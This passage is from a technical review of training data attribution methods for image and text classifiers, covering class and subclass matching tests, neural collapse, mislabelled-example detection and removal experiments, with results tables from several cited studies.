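If the activations are never negative, as after a ReLU, the second factor is never negative. Training examples with the test image's label then score zero or more, and all others score zero or less. The method passes as long as one example with that label shares some activation with the test image, even though the network has learned nothing. With all ten classes tied, one could even pick the "predicted" class at random and the method would still pass.

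This follows from the formula and is not a reported experiment. A real untrained network's probabilities are only roughly equal, but small differences between them barely change the two residual cosines. The calculation also covers only the output layer's gradient, while Hanawa and colleagues used the gradient for all the weights.

Training may not change the residual cosines. Heo and colleagues consider a model that gives every correct label a probability of 1 − δ and divides δ equally among the other C − 1 classes. The dot product of two residuals is δ²C/(C − 1) for the same label and −δ²C/(C − 1)² for different labels. The ratio of the second to the first is −1/(C − 1), which for ten classes is again −1/9, whatever the value of δ. A network that gives every correct label a probability of 99% therefore has the same residual cosines as one that gives it 10%.

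### Similarity scores that don't use labels

Representation similarity doesn't use either example's label, and its score on the class test is close to the network's accuracy for six of the seven networks.

| Network | Model accuracy | Last-layer distance | Last-layer cosine | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Segment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
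| TREC | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| AGNews | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Vehicle | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

This is probably because the last layer feeds directly into the output, so inputs with similar activations usually get the same prediction. The nearest training example therefore tends to share the test input's predicted class. But the test checks the training example's label, which matches the network's prediction for that example only as often as the network classifies its training data correctly.

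MobileNetV2 fits this explanation, even though its last-layer score is well above its accuracy on new photographs. It is by far the largest network and had already trained on all 50,000 photographs, so it probably labels nearly all the training examples correctly. Its training accuracy would show whether it does, but the paper doesn't report it.

The small network may classify a test photograph as a cat and also misclassify a training photograph of a dog as a cat. If the dog is nearest in the last layer, representation similarity fails the identical-class test, although the network does process the two photographs alike. Gradient cosine ranks this dog near the bottom. The residual cosine is about −0.75 if the network gives the dog photograph a "cat" probability near 1 and divides its remaining probability for the test photograph evenly among the other classes. The low ranking also makes sense,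 because training on the dog photograph with the label "dog" pushes the network away from predicting "cat".

The two methods estimate different effects. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) interprets both scores as the effect of one small training step. For gradient similarity, the step reduces the training example's loss, which depends on its label, and the score estimates the effect on the test example's loss. For representation similarity, the step uses an auxiliary loss constructed so that only the features matter.

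Comparing their class scores is therefore unfair. On the small CIFAR-10 network, gradient cosine scores 0.99 and last-layer cosine scores 0.78, but the label could account for the whole gap, so the difference isn't evidence that gradient cosine finds better precedents.

### In defence of the test

Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that the class test may look trivial, but they designed it to expose methods that produce nonsensical explanations, and it does. For a method that uses the label, failing the test is more informative than passing it. On the same logistic regression with 35% accuracy, the influence function scores 0.09 and the Fisher kernel 0.20. Both formulas contain the same residuals as gradient cosine, so something else in the calculation must outweigh the label.

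For influence functions, part of the reason can be legitimate. In Koh and Liang's logistic regression on handwritten digits, pixel values are never negative, so a plain gradient dot product would count every training seven as helpful for a test seven. The inverse Hessian can make the factor that compares the two images negative, so some training sevens count as harmful.

Matching a label counts little in a method's favor when that label was one of its inputs, although one can also argue that it is reasonable for a method that explains a prediction to use the predicted class. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a related problem with methods that score input features. If such a method uses the true label to choose features, a classifier can do better with the chosen few than with all of them, so the evaluation overstates how useful the explanation is. The class test uses no hidden information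 of this kind, since anyone using the model knows what it predicted.

Every method, including the influence function, scores 1.00 on the identical-class test if we discard training examples whose labels differ from the predicted class before ranking the rest. This doesn't make the remaining examples good explanations, because an influence function could still favour outliers within the predicted class.

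*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a similar warning about image generators. For one generated picture of a car, nearly all the methods it compared mostly retrieved training pictures of cars. These methods included image encoders that measure only visual similarity and don't use the generator. The encoders did relatively poorly on a test that measured the effect of removing the selected pictures from the training data.

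### Fairer comparisons

The usual baseline for the class test is a random choice, as in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024). For methods that use labels, a better baseline is the rule mentioned earlier, which looks up a training example with the predicted label. It scores 1.00 on every dataset, and also on the top-10 version of the test if each class has at least ten training examples. Gradient cosine averages 0.996, which is far above chance but slightly below this baseline.

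The lookup is also a useful comparison when researchers judge methods by eye. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* favors gradient cosine over influence functions and illustrates this with the top ten training images for one test image. Even if all ten were of the right class, that alone would not show that the method works well, since a lookup can also return ten such images.

Another option is to make representation similarity take labels into account. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) does this for models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its method, TreeSim, measures how often two examples end up in the same leaf of a tree, giving more weight to leaves with few training examples. This similarity is never negative. TreeSim leaves it unchanged if the examples' labels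 match and flips its sign if they don't, so the method is practically guaranteed to pass the class test.

Brophy and colleagues instead compared methods on 22 datasets by changing the training data and retraining, with random scores as a baseline. TreeSim was among the better methods when they changed the labels of the training examples ranked highest for a prediction. In the other experiments, BoostIn, their version of TracIn, generally matched or beat the other methods. A class test could not have revealed TreeSim's strengths and weaknesses, because TreeSim would have had a near-perfect score throughout.

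One could also remove the true labels from the gradient methods by computing each training example's gradient with the class the model predicts for it. The top-ranked example would then usually share the test input's predicted class, but its true label would match only if the model had classified that example correctly. For the logistic regression with 35% accuracy, gradient cosine's score should fall from 1.00 to roughly the model's accuracy on its training photographs. Leaving out the output layer's gradient would not be enough, because the residual also enters the gradients of all the earlier layers. Kim and colleagues call for a comparable control in language models, with baselines that hold the answer format fixed.

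The most direct control is to rank only the training examples with the predicted label and compare the methods on something other than class. In the untrained network with equal probabilities, these examples all have a residual cosine of 1, so the output-layer gradient cosine ranks them in the same order as the last-layer cosine and loses its advantage. In a trained network, the residual cosines within a class vary between 1/2 and 1, depending on how the model distributes probability among the other classes. This variation seems to carry little information about finer categories, since Hanawa and colleagues found that residual cosine alone scored around chance on hidden subclasses.

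## Hidden subclasses: a harder test and what it presupposes

Gradient methods match the predicted class easily because the class label is one of their inputs. The identical subclass test removes this advantage. Hanawa and colleagues randomly split a dataset's classes into two groups, A and B, and train the model to predict only the group. With CIFAR-10, group A might contain cats, trucks, frogs, ships and deer. The attribution method then ranks the training photographs for a new photograph of a cat. It passes if the top-ranked photograph also shows a cat, although neither the model nor the method has received the label "cat".

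Let s(z) be the original class of example z, and let z̄ be the training example with the highest score for z. The method passes on z if s(z̄) = s(z), and the top-k version requires all k highest-scoring training examples to have class s(z). The test uses only correct predictions because if the model puts a cat in group B, a method that looks for training examples labelled B can't find a cat, since B contains none.

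With two groups, the residual can't distinguish the subclasses. If the model gives group A probability p, the residual is (1 − p) × (−1, 1) for an example labelled A and p × (1, −1) for one labelled B. The cosine between two residuals is therefore 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't, so all training examples in group A tie. This explains why Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual cosine alone scored around chance.

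A rule that returns a random training example from the predicted group does somewhat better than one that picks from the whole training set. Suppose there are C equally common classes, m of them in group A. Then m/C of the test points belong to A, and the rule finds the right class for 1/m of them, which adds 1/C to its success rate. Group B adds another 1/C, so the rule scores 2/C however the classes are split. That is 0.20 for ten classes and 0.50 for four.

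### Why the groups are random

Hanawa and colleagues merged the classes into random groups rather than natural ones, such as animals and vehicles, because a natural grouping would favour methods that happen to suit that taxonomy. They also respond to the objection that some users would accept a frog as the precedent for calling a cat an animal. They argue that other users may have a different taxonomy in mind, and that only an example from the same subclass is plausible to everyone.

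Random grouping also makes the test easier. A network can recognise a group of animals by features that most animals share, but a cat and a truck have little in common, so a network that has to group them must learn something about each. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, compared the two kinds of grouping on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 official superclasses. In a network trained on the official superclasses, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped in the last layer, as did crabs and lobsters. A network trained on randomly merged classes separated the subclasses much better.

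There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses images that contain some features common to the whole class and others specific to a subclass. If a class has k subclasses, each subclass's features are about k times rarer in the training data than the common ones. The network therefore learns mostly the common features, and by the end of training it "almost cannot detect subclass features". Randomly merged classes have few common features, so this argument hardly applies to them. A good score on randomly merged classes may therefore overstate how well a method would find the subclasses of a natural class, such as breeds of dog.

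### The success rates

The table shows each method's average over all the models Hanawa and colleagues tested it on, and its results for the seven neural networks.

| Method | Average | MNIST | Segment | TREC | Vehicle | AGNews | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.753 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| All-layer cosine | 0.738 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
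| Relative influence function | 0.659 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.15 | – |
| Last-layer cosine | 0.636 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Raw-input cosine | 0.621 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.403 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Influence function | 0.309 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.06 | – |
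| Fisher kernel | 0.180 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 | – |
| *Random example from the predicted group, 2/C* | *about 0.33* | *0.20* | *0.29* | *about 0.33* | *0.50* | *0.50* | *0.20* | *0.20* |

Gradient cosine has the highest average, but its average includes the six logistic regressions, and those for representation similarity don't. On the seven networks alone, all-layer cosine averages 0.74 and gradient cosine 0.72, and each beats the other on some datasets.

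All-layer cosine beats gradient cosine by the most on MobileNetV2, where it scores 0.71 and gradient cosine scores 0.54. Hanawa and colleagues reject all-layer cosine because it failed weight randomization on MNIST, but on MobileNetV2 it passed that test easily and scored 0.97 on the identical class test. It arguably has the best overall results on MobileNetV2, the largest network in the study.

Last-layer similarity does poorly on CIFAR-10. On MobileNetV2 it scores 0.32 by cosine and 0.29 by distance, compared with 0.29 for raw pixels. Across the seven networks, last-layer cosine and raw-input cosine both average about 0.64. On average, the influence function and the Fisher kernel do worse than picking a random example from the predicted group, probably for the same reasons they fail the identical class test.

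The top-10 version is much harder. On CIFAR-10 the best result is 0.16, for all-layer cosine on MobileNetV2. Gradient cosine scores 0.06 on the same network and 0.01 on the small one. A steep drop is expected, because ten independent choices that are each right 54% of the time would all be right only 0.2% of the time. But a user who looks at ten precedents for a cat will nearly always see some other kind of object among them. On the MNIST network, all-layer cosine still scores 0.89 and gradient cosine 0.86.

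### Whether the networks represent the subclasses

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* uses the same test and mentions that it assumes the network learns to tell the subclasses in a group apart, although the training labels don't require it to. Hanawa and colleagues accept that any explanation will fail the test if the model doesn't distinguish subclasses. But this is true only of explanations drawn from the model. Raw-pixel similarity doesn't use the model, so it can still pass.

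To check the assumption, they plotted all the hidden activations of each network in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The clusters were relatively clear for MNIST and TREC but had no explicit boundaries for CIFAR-10 and AGNews. They concluded that the subclasses are "not mixed completely random" and that the models capture them, perhaps imperfectly.

This is weak evidence because the plots combine all the layers, and the early layers stay close to the input, so some of the clusters may already have been in the raw data. Handwritten digits, for example, are easy to tell apart by their pixels. The same plots for an untrained network would have helped to settle this, as would the accuracy of a simple classifier trained to predict the subclasses from each layer. Even clear clusters wouldn't show that the network uses the subclasses to make its predictions.

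Hanawa and colleagues also don't say whether they pre-trained the CIFAR-10 models for this test on the merged labels. If they used the original ten labels, the networks had learned the subclasses directly.

### Neural collapse

Research on *neural collapse* gives a more specific reason to doubt the assumption, at least for the last layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets and kept training long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. In this final phase, the last-layer activations of all the training images in a class moved towards a single point, the class mean. Researchers commonly measure this with

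NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C,

where Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. NC1 approaches zero as the variation within classes becomes negligible compared with the distances between them.

In the subclass test, the labels are A and B. If the collapse were complete, every training cat, truck and frog in group A would have the same last-layer activations, and last-layer similarity would rank them all equally. The output-layer gradient would not separate them either, because it is the residual multiplied by these activations. Methods that use earlier layers could still distinguish the subclasses. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) found some collapse in most hidden layers, typically more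 in the deeper ones.

The results for MobileNetV2 fit this account well. Last-layer cosine scores 1.00 on the identical class test, where the last layer has to separate only the training labels. It scores 0.32 on the subclass test, well below gradient cosine and all-layer cosine, which both use the earlier layers. But Hanawa and colleagues didn't measure NC1, so the account remains a conjecture.

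Collapse is also less likely in the small CIFAR-10 network, which puts only 84% of test photographs in the right group and may never have fitted its training data closely. Its last-layer cosine similarity still scores only 0.33. The last layer has only 16 activations, which may hold too little information about the photographs.

How far a network collapses depends a good deal on how it is trained. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six wide hidden layers for 300 passes through the data. In the last hidden layer, NC1 fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. But *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse on two image and two text datasets within a standard number of training steps. A possible reason is that the training loss and the variation within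 classes converge on different time scales, as *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how much subclass information their last layers retain.

Even a collapsed layer can contain this information. Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet-18 on the pairs until its last layer collapsed. Small variation remained in the activations, and when they projected the activations to two dimensions, an unsupervised algorithm found two clusters within each pair. They used these clusters as labels to train a simple linear classifier, which identified the original ten classes with more than 93% accuracy on test photographs, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after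 1,000 passes through the data.

An attribution method needs only the order of the similarities, so even tiny differences between cats and trucks could be enough. But cosine and distance count every direction equally, whereas a linear classifier can pick out the few that separate the subclasses. Yang and colleagues also found the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings.

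Another kind of training, supervised contrastive training, pulls together the representations of examples with the same label. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) reports experiments in which networks trained this way learned some subclasses early on and later unlearned them.

A faithful method should fail the test if the network has discarded the distinction between subclasses. If a network processes the cats and frogs in group A in exactly the same way, a training frog explains its prediction for a new cat as well as a training cat does. A method that reliably returned cats would be using information that played no part in the prediction, so its explanations would be plausible but not faithful. A low score can therefore mean either that the method is flawed or that the network doesn't distinguish the subclasses, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

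### What raw inputs already achieve

The test has the opposite weakness on easy datasets, where a method can pass without using the model. Raw-pixel cosine scores 0.95 on the MNIST network's test images, because two images of the same digit usually have ink in the same places. This is close to gradient cosine's 0.97 and better than last-layer cosine's 0.89. On TREC, raw-input cosine matches or beats every method in the table.

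A stronger baseline is the nearest training input among those with the predicted label. Hanawa and colleagues didn't test it separately, but their logistic regression results include a method very close to it, gradient cosine. With two groups, the residual factor in gradient cosine is always 1 or −1. Apart from a slight effect of the bias terms, gradient cosine is then the cosine between the raw inputs, with its sign reversed if the labels differ. If the inputs are never negative, as with pixel brightness or word counts, the method ranks training inputs from the predicted group first, in order of their cosine similarity to the test input.

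| Dataset | Gradient cosine, logistic regression | Gradient cosine, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| AGNews | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 0.43 (small network), 0.54 (MobileNetV2) |

Gradient cosine benefits from a neural network's learned features only on CIFAR-10. The comparison is slightly uneven because each model's score covers only the test points it classified correctly. But raw-input cosine differs by at most 0.04 between the two sets of test points on each of these datasets, so the two sets seem about equally hard.

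The CIFAR-10 results are therefore the most informative, because raw similarity predicts the subclass poorly there. All-layer cosine scores 0.71 on MobileNetV2, which is far above anything that pixels and labels achieve and much better evidence for a method than 0.98 on MNIST. quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial* still demonstrates its version of the test, SubclassDetection, on MNIST with random groups, though users can specify their own groups and datasets.

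### A method that passes all three tests

It is possible to construct a method that passes all three tests on MNIST and uses the network only for its predicted label. This is an invented example, not one from the literature. For each test image, the method takes the following steps:

1. Ask the network for its predicted label.
2. Among the training images with that label, find the one with the highest pixel cosine to the test image and rank it first.
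3. Put all the other training images in random order, with a new shuffle each time.

**Weight randomization.** The trained and random networks each rank the n = 5,500 training images, in random order after the first image. If both networks predict the same label, they rank the same image first, and the expected Spearman correlation is 3/(n + 1), or about 0.0005. If they rank different images first, the expected correlation is even closer to zero. The method therefore passes the test whether or not the two networks predict the same label.

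In the identical-class test, the top-ranked image always has the predicted label, so the success rate is exactly 1.00. Gradient cosine scores 0.99 on the MNIST network.

**Identical subclass.** The network now predicts group A or B, and the test includes only correct predictions. If the nearest training image shows the right digit, it belongs to the predicted group, so it is also the nearest image within that group. The method therefore succeeds whenever raw-pixel cosine does, and it scores at least 0.95 on the MNIST network's test images. The logistic regression result suggests a score of about 0.98.

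The method would fail the top-10 tests because its ranking is random after first place. Starting the ranking with the ten nearest images that have the predicted label, and shuffling only the rest, fixes this. The expected correlation under weight randomization is still only about 0.005. The top-10 class score becomes 1.00, and the top-10 subclass score should be close to the 0.87 that gradient cosine reached with logistic regression, compared with 0.86 on the neural network.

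So on MNIST, this method does about as well as gradient cosine on every test. But it would give the same top example for any two networks that predict the same label, even if they relied on different features of the image.

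## Methods that fail class matching and find mislabelled examples

Some methods that do badly on the class tests are very good at finding mislabelled training examples, a common practical use of attribution scores. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on the same methods to evaluate a new one, also called DualView. It refits a network's last layer as a support vector machine, a classifier that depends only on the training examples near its decision boundaries. Most of their tests used 4,000 test images.

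### Opposite results on MNIST

For the mislabelling test, Yolcu and colleagues changed the labels of a random part of the training set and trained a network on the result. They summed the absolute values of each training example's scores over all the test images, sorted the training set by this total, and measured how early the wrong labels appeared. After rescaling, their measure equals the AUC, as in the earlier label-flipping test with untrained networks.

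| Method | Identical class | Finding mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, last layer only | 0.107 | 0.991 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.979 | 0.030 |
| *Random scores* | *0.10* | *0.50* |

With 4,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.005, so the influence function's class score is barely distinguishable from chance. But the influence function almost always ranks a mislabelled digit above a correctly labelled one.

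High-loss examples have large gradients, which cause failures on the class test and can also explain why these methods find mislabelled examples. If an image of an 8 is labelled "3" and the network still classifies it as an 8, the image gets a large positive or negative influence score for almost every test image, which puts it near the top of the summed list.

The method in the second row uses gradients of the network's pre-softmax output for one class, whereas the gradient cosine of earlier sections uses gradients of the loss. The score is the dot product of the test image's gradient for the predicted class and the training example's gradient for its own label, divided by the length of the training gradient. A high loss therefore does not raise a training example's score. In the output layer, the gradient for a class is zero except at that class's own weights, so this layer adds to the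 score only if the training label matches the predicted class, which helps the method pass the class test.

It probably also explains the 0.030. The 8 labelled "3" gets low scores from test images of 8s, because its label doesn't match, and from test images of 3s, because it doesn't look like them. A correctly labelled 3 gets high scores from all the 3s. Mislabelled examples collect at the bottom of the list, so reversing the list would turn 0.030 into 0.970. Gradient similarity contains almost as much information about the wrong labels as the influence function does, but the test scores the list from the top.

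Other researchers have used the direction of the gradient to find label errors. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a procedure, first applied to datasets of source code, that compares each training example with a trusted reference set using influence functions, gradient dot products or gradient cosines. The examples with the most negative scores are the most likely to be mislabelled. The idea is that a mislabelled example's gradient is long and points against the gradients of normal examples. Cosine discards the length but keeps the direction, so a method that passes the class test can also find wrong labels if the ranking keeps the sign of the scores.

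Simple rules can do well on either test. Ranking the training set by loss finds most wrong labels as long as the network hasn't memorised them, but the ranking is the same for every test image, so it scores about 0.10 on the class test. Looking up a training example with the predicted label scores 1.00 on the class test and about 0.50 on mislabelling. A combined rule gives each training example a score equal to its loss if its label matches the prediction, and zero otherwise. This rule should do well on both tests, although it never compares a training image with the test image.

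### One definition, several implementations

The last-layer influence function scored 0.835 on the class test on CIFAR-10 and 0.107 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18, and the MNIST network had three convolutional and three fully connected layers. Hanawa and colleagues had found a score of only 0.10 on CIFAR-10, using all the weights of a much smaller network.

Using only the last layer turns the calculation into logistic regression on the network's learned features. The loss is then convex, so negative curvature can't explain the failure on MNIST. How closely each network fits its data might explain it, since outliers dominate more easily when the fit is close. In the later version of these experiments, the ResNet-18 was trained with random cropping, flipping and a penalty on large weights, which may have left ordinary photographs with larger gradients. No experiment separates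 these possibilities.

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2025), the published successor to *DualView*, revises the tests. Its class score is the share of the five top-ranked examples that have the predicted class, averaged over 2,000 test images. Its mislabelling test ranks each training example by its score for itself. For the gradient dot product, this score is the squared length of the example's gradient, so the test directly rewards sensitivity to length. For gradient cosine, the score is 1 for every example, so the method can't rank them and has no result.

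The revised comparison also includes ResNet-50 on the animal photographs of AwA2, and three ways of approximating the influence function:

- LiSSA estimates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient by repeated small updates. Yolcu and colleagues applied it to the last layer only, and it still took 35 minutes per test image on AwA2.
- Arnoldi iteration finds the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, and ignores the other directions.
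- EK-FAC, which also appeared in the GPT-2 comparison, builds its approximation from the Fisher information matrix.

DualDA, the successor to DualView, had a perfect class score on AwA2. Most other methods scored below 0.2, and the paper names only representer points, Arnoldi and TracIn as exceptions. The three approximations of the influence function therefore seem to have scored differently on the same network.

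Gradient cosine isn't among the exceptions either, although it never scored below 0.97 in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Yolcu and colleagues compressed each gradient to 128 numbers by random projection. The cosine between two unrelated gradients then varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√128, or about 0.09. Among 10,000 unrelated training images, the highest cosine would typically be about a third, enough to outrank a real but weak match. This can't be the whole explanation, because TracIn used the same compression and did better, though it also sums over several checkpoints.

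DualDA's perfect score follows from its formula, as TreeSim's would. DualDA scores a training example by taking the dot product of the two images' last-layer activations and multiplying it by a coefficient for that example. The coefficient is zero or positive if the example has the predicted class, and zero or negative otherwise. ReLU activations are never negative, so only training examples of the predicted class can score above zero. Representer points have the same pattern of signs.

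Yolcu and colleagues also changed the subclass test by merging the classes into dissimilar pairs, so picking a random example from the predicted pair is right about half the time. DualDA scored between 0.72 and 0.96 on MNIST and between 0.45 and 0.70 on AwA2, depending on a setting that controls how many training examples get a nonzero score. Its lowest score on AwA2 was slightly worse than random picking. No method scored above 0.8 on AwA2.

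DualDA's result on *shortcut detection* depends on the same setting. In this test, the researchers add a small box or frame to some training images of one class, so that the network learns to associate the mark with that class. When the mark causes a wrong prediction on a test image, the marked training images should rank highest. On MNIST, DualDA failed at three settings and got a perfect score at another.

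On AwA2, nearly all the other methods failed shortcut detection, including Arnoldi and TracIn, which had done better than most on class matching. Most of them found mislabelled examples reasonably well. Representer points were the exception, even though their score for a training example on itself also grows with its residual. High loss therefore doesn't explain every result, though refitting the last layer until it converges may shrink the residuals of the wrong labels.

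### How quanda classifies the tests

The quanda toolkit paper by Bareeva and colleagues, like the toolkit's documentation, classifies weight randomization as a heuristic and class matching as a practical task. It calls class matching *class detection* and groups it with subclass, mislabelling and shortcut detection. The paper describes the task as inferring a test example's label from the labels of its top-scored training examples. Few people need a tool for this, since the model has already predicted a class, and quanda's code example passes that class to the attribution method.

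The classification still matters because it changes what a low score means. A method that fails a heuristic lacks something that explanations in general should have, while a method that fails a task is only unsuitable for that task. Researchers haven't agreed on which reading is right. Yolcu, a joint first author of the quanda paper, also co-wrote the DualXDA paper, yet the latter calls the two class tests sanity checks. According to quanda's current documentation, attributions should be expected to predict the class only if they are based on similarity, which would mean that a low score for an influence function isn't an error.

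Bareeva and colleagues' own experiment used a ResNet-18 that had been pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on two altered versions of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs:

- In one version, they merged all the cat classes into one and all the dog classes into another, put a yellow box on 20% of the pomegranate photographs, and added 200 sketches of pandas labelled "basketball". The network reached an accuracy of 56%.
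- In the other, they mislabelled 30% of the images. The network reached 43%.

They compared representer points, influence functions (by Arnoldi iteration), TracIn, TRAK and random scores on subclass detection, mislabelling detection, shortcut detection and two heuristics, but not on class detection. They warn that several methods were at a disadvantage. TRAK used one model, though it works better with many, and the influence functions and TracIn used only the last layer. The results therefore demonstrate the toolkit more than they rank the methods at their best.

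The subclass test in this experiment differs from Hanawa and colleagues' version because cats and dogs are natural groups. A network trained on a natural group is less likely to learn its subclasses, as the previous section explained. But ImageNet labels many breeds separately, so the pretrained network had already learned to distinguish them. A good score might depend on breed distinctions retained from pretraining.

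The panda sketches test one of the two heuristics, the identical class test. When the network classifies a new panda sketch as "basketball", a method should rank the panda sketches in the training set highest, because the network learned this association from them. A method that ranked a photograph of a real basketball highest would also pass, so the test is too lenient here, though it may be too strict for influence functions elsewhere.

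The other heuristic, *top-K cardinality*, counts the distinct training examples that appear in the top k across all test inputs, as a share of the largest possible number. A method that returns the same few outliers every time gets a very low score. The test detects this repetition without assuming anything about classes, but a low score doesn't show that the repetition is wrong, since an outlier may really affect many predictions.

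The DualXDA paper averages each method's rank across its seven tests. By this average, DualDA comes fourth on MNIST, second on CIFAR-10 and first on AwA2. Class matching and mislabelling detection can reward opposite behaviour, so the average depends a good deal on which tests are included.

### Is it an error to return the wrong class?

Hanawa and colleagues reject methods that fail the class test as sources of precedents, because irrelevant precedents make users trust the model less. Someone who defines attribution by the effect of removing an example and retraining can reply that users' trust has no bearing on whether an attribution is correct. If deleting a truck image would change the prediction for a cat image more than deleting any cat image would, the truck image is the correct answer.

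Such cases are possible in principle. Suppose a network gives a test photograph of a cat probabilities of 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", and a training photograph of a truck 60% for "truck" and 40% for "dog". Over the classes cat, dog and truck, the residuals are (−0.4, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, −0.4), and their dot product is 0.16. A training cat that the network classifies with 99% confidence, with the other 1% on "dog", has the residual (−0.01, 0.01, 0), and its dot product with the test residual is 0.008. If the last-layer activations of the two training photographs are equally similar to those of the test photograph, a small training step on the truck improves the cat prediction 20 times as much as one on the training cat. The truck has this effect because training on it makes "dog" less likely, although a person would find it baffling as a precedent for the cat prediction.

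Such effects also occur in practice. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, removing a dog example changed how well a model learned about cats.

This defence works only if the scores accurately predict the effect of removing training examples, and a low class score doesn't establish that. The DualXDA paper has some relevant evidence. Yolcu and colleagues ranked all the training images by their average absolute score over the test set, then retrained the networks on parts of the ranking. The table shows test accuracy after retraining on only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tenth.

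| Method | MNIST, highest tenth | MNIST, lowest tenth | CIFAR-10, highest tenth | CIFAR-10, lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, LiSSA | 97.1% | 98.2% | 68.7% | 71.2% |
| Influence function, Arnoldi | 98.2% | 75.0% | 40.4% | 65.8% |
| Influence function, EK-FAC | 98.4% | 74.8% | 35.8% | 63.3% |
| Gradient dot product | 98.3% | 72.7% | 39.0% | 61.3% |
| Gradient cosine | 94.5% | 93.9% | 27.5% | 44.5% |

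The images LiSSA ranks in the highest and lowest tenths are about equally useful on both datasets. Its ranking seems only weakly related to which images matter for accuracy, so it would be hard to argue that LiSSA fails class matching here because it accurately estimates the effect of removing images. Arnoldi and EK-FAC separate useful from less useful images, and on MNIST they do this much better than gradient cosine. This supports the view that a method can find important training data without being a good source of precedents.

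On CIFAR-10, training on the highest-ranked tenth of the examples gives lower accuracy than training on the lowest-ranked tenth, for every method in the table. That fits the idea that top-ranked photographs tend to be unusual, so a network can't learn from them what a typical cat looks like. But the experiment removes 90% of the data at once and measures overall accuracy, so it can't show whether the top-ranked example for one prediction had the largest effect on that prediction.

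A removal test can also give a misleadingly good result. When Yolcu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 90% of the AwA2 images, LiSSA did best, with accuracy falling to 9.19%. But retraining on only LiSSA's highest-ranked images also gave poor results. The top half gave 51% accuracy, compared with at least 89% for every other method, and the top 20%, 70% and 90% gave 34%, 68% and 87%. These accuracies are close to the share of data kept, as expected if the ranking sorted the images into blocks by class. Keeping half the images would then keep about half the classes, and the network would misclassify every test image from a missing class. If so, LiSSA did well in the removal test because the test removed whole classes rather than because LiSSA identified influential photographs.

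One could get more direct evidence by measuring each example's effect through retraining and counting how often the most helpful example has the predicted class, but noise makes this hard. Suppose one trains M networks on random halves of 5,000 photographs and compares the average output for a test image with and without each photograph in the training set. If the output varies between networks with a standard deviation of σ, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 2σ/√M. With 300 networks this is 0.12σ, and the largest of the 5,000 estimates would typically be about 0.42σ even if no photograph had any effect. Reducing that largest estimate to 0.1σ would take about 5,400 networks.

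If noise decides which photograph ranks first, that photograph will have the predicted class only about one time in ten. A low match rate from a few hundred networks could therefore mean either that influential examples often come from other classes or that the estimates are too noisy. A high match rate would be more informative, because noise alone can't produce it. Hammoudeh and Lowd's deletion experiments suggest that the two standards conflict less for groups of examples, since dividing by gradient length did no harm on average in those experiments.

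The two standards, class matching and finding mislabelled examples, suit different users. A doctor who asks why a model classified a scan as a tumour wants a comparable case, so a method that returns a mislabelled scan of something else has failed, even if that scan strongly affected training. An engineer cleaning the same dataset wants to see the mislabelled scan first and has no use for a list of typical tumours. Sometimes one example serves both users. If a model calls a cat "dog" because a nearly identical training photograph of a cat was labelled "dog", a method that returns that photograph passes the identical class test and shows the engineer which label to correct.

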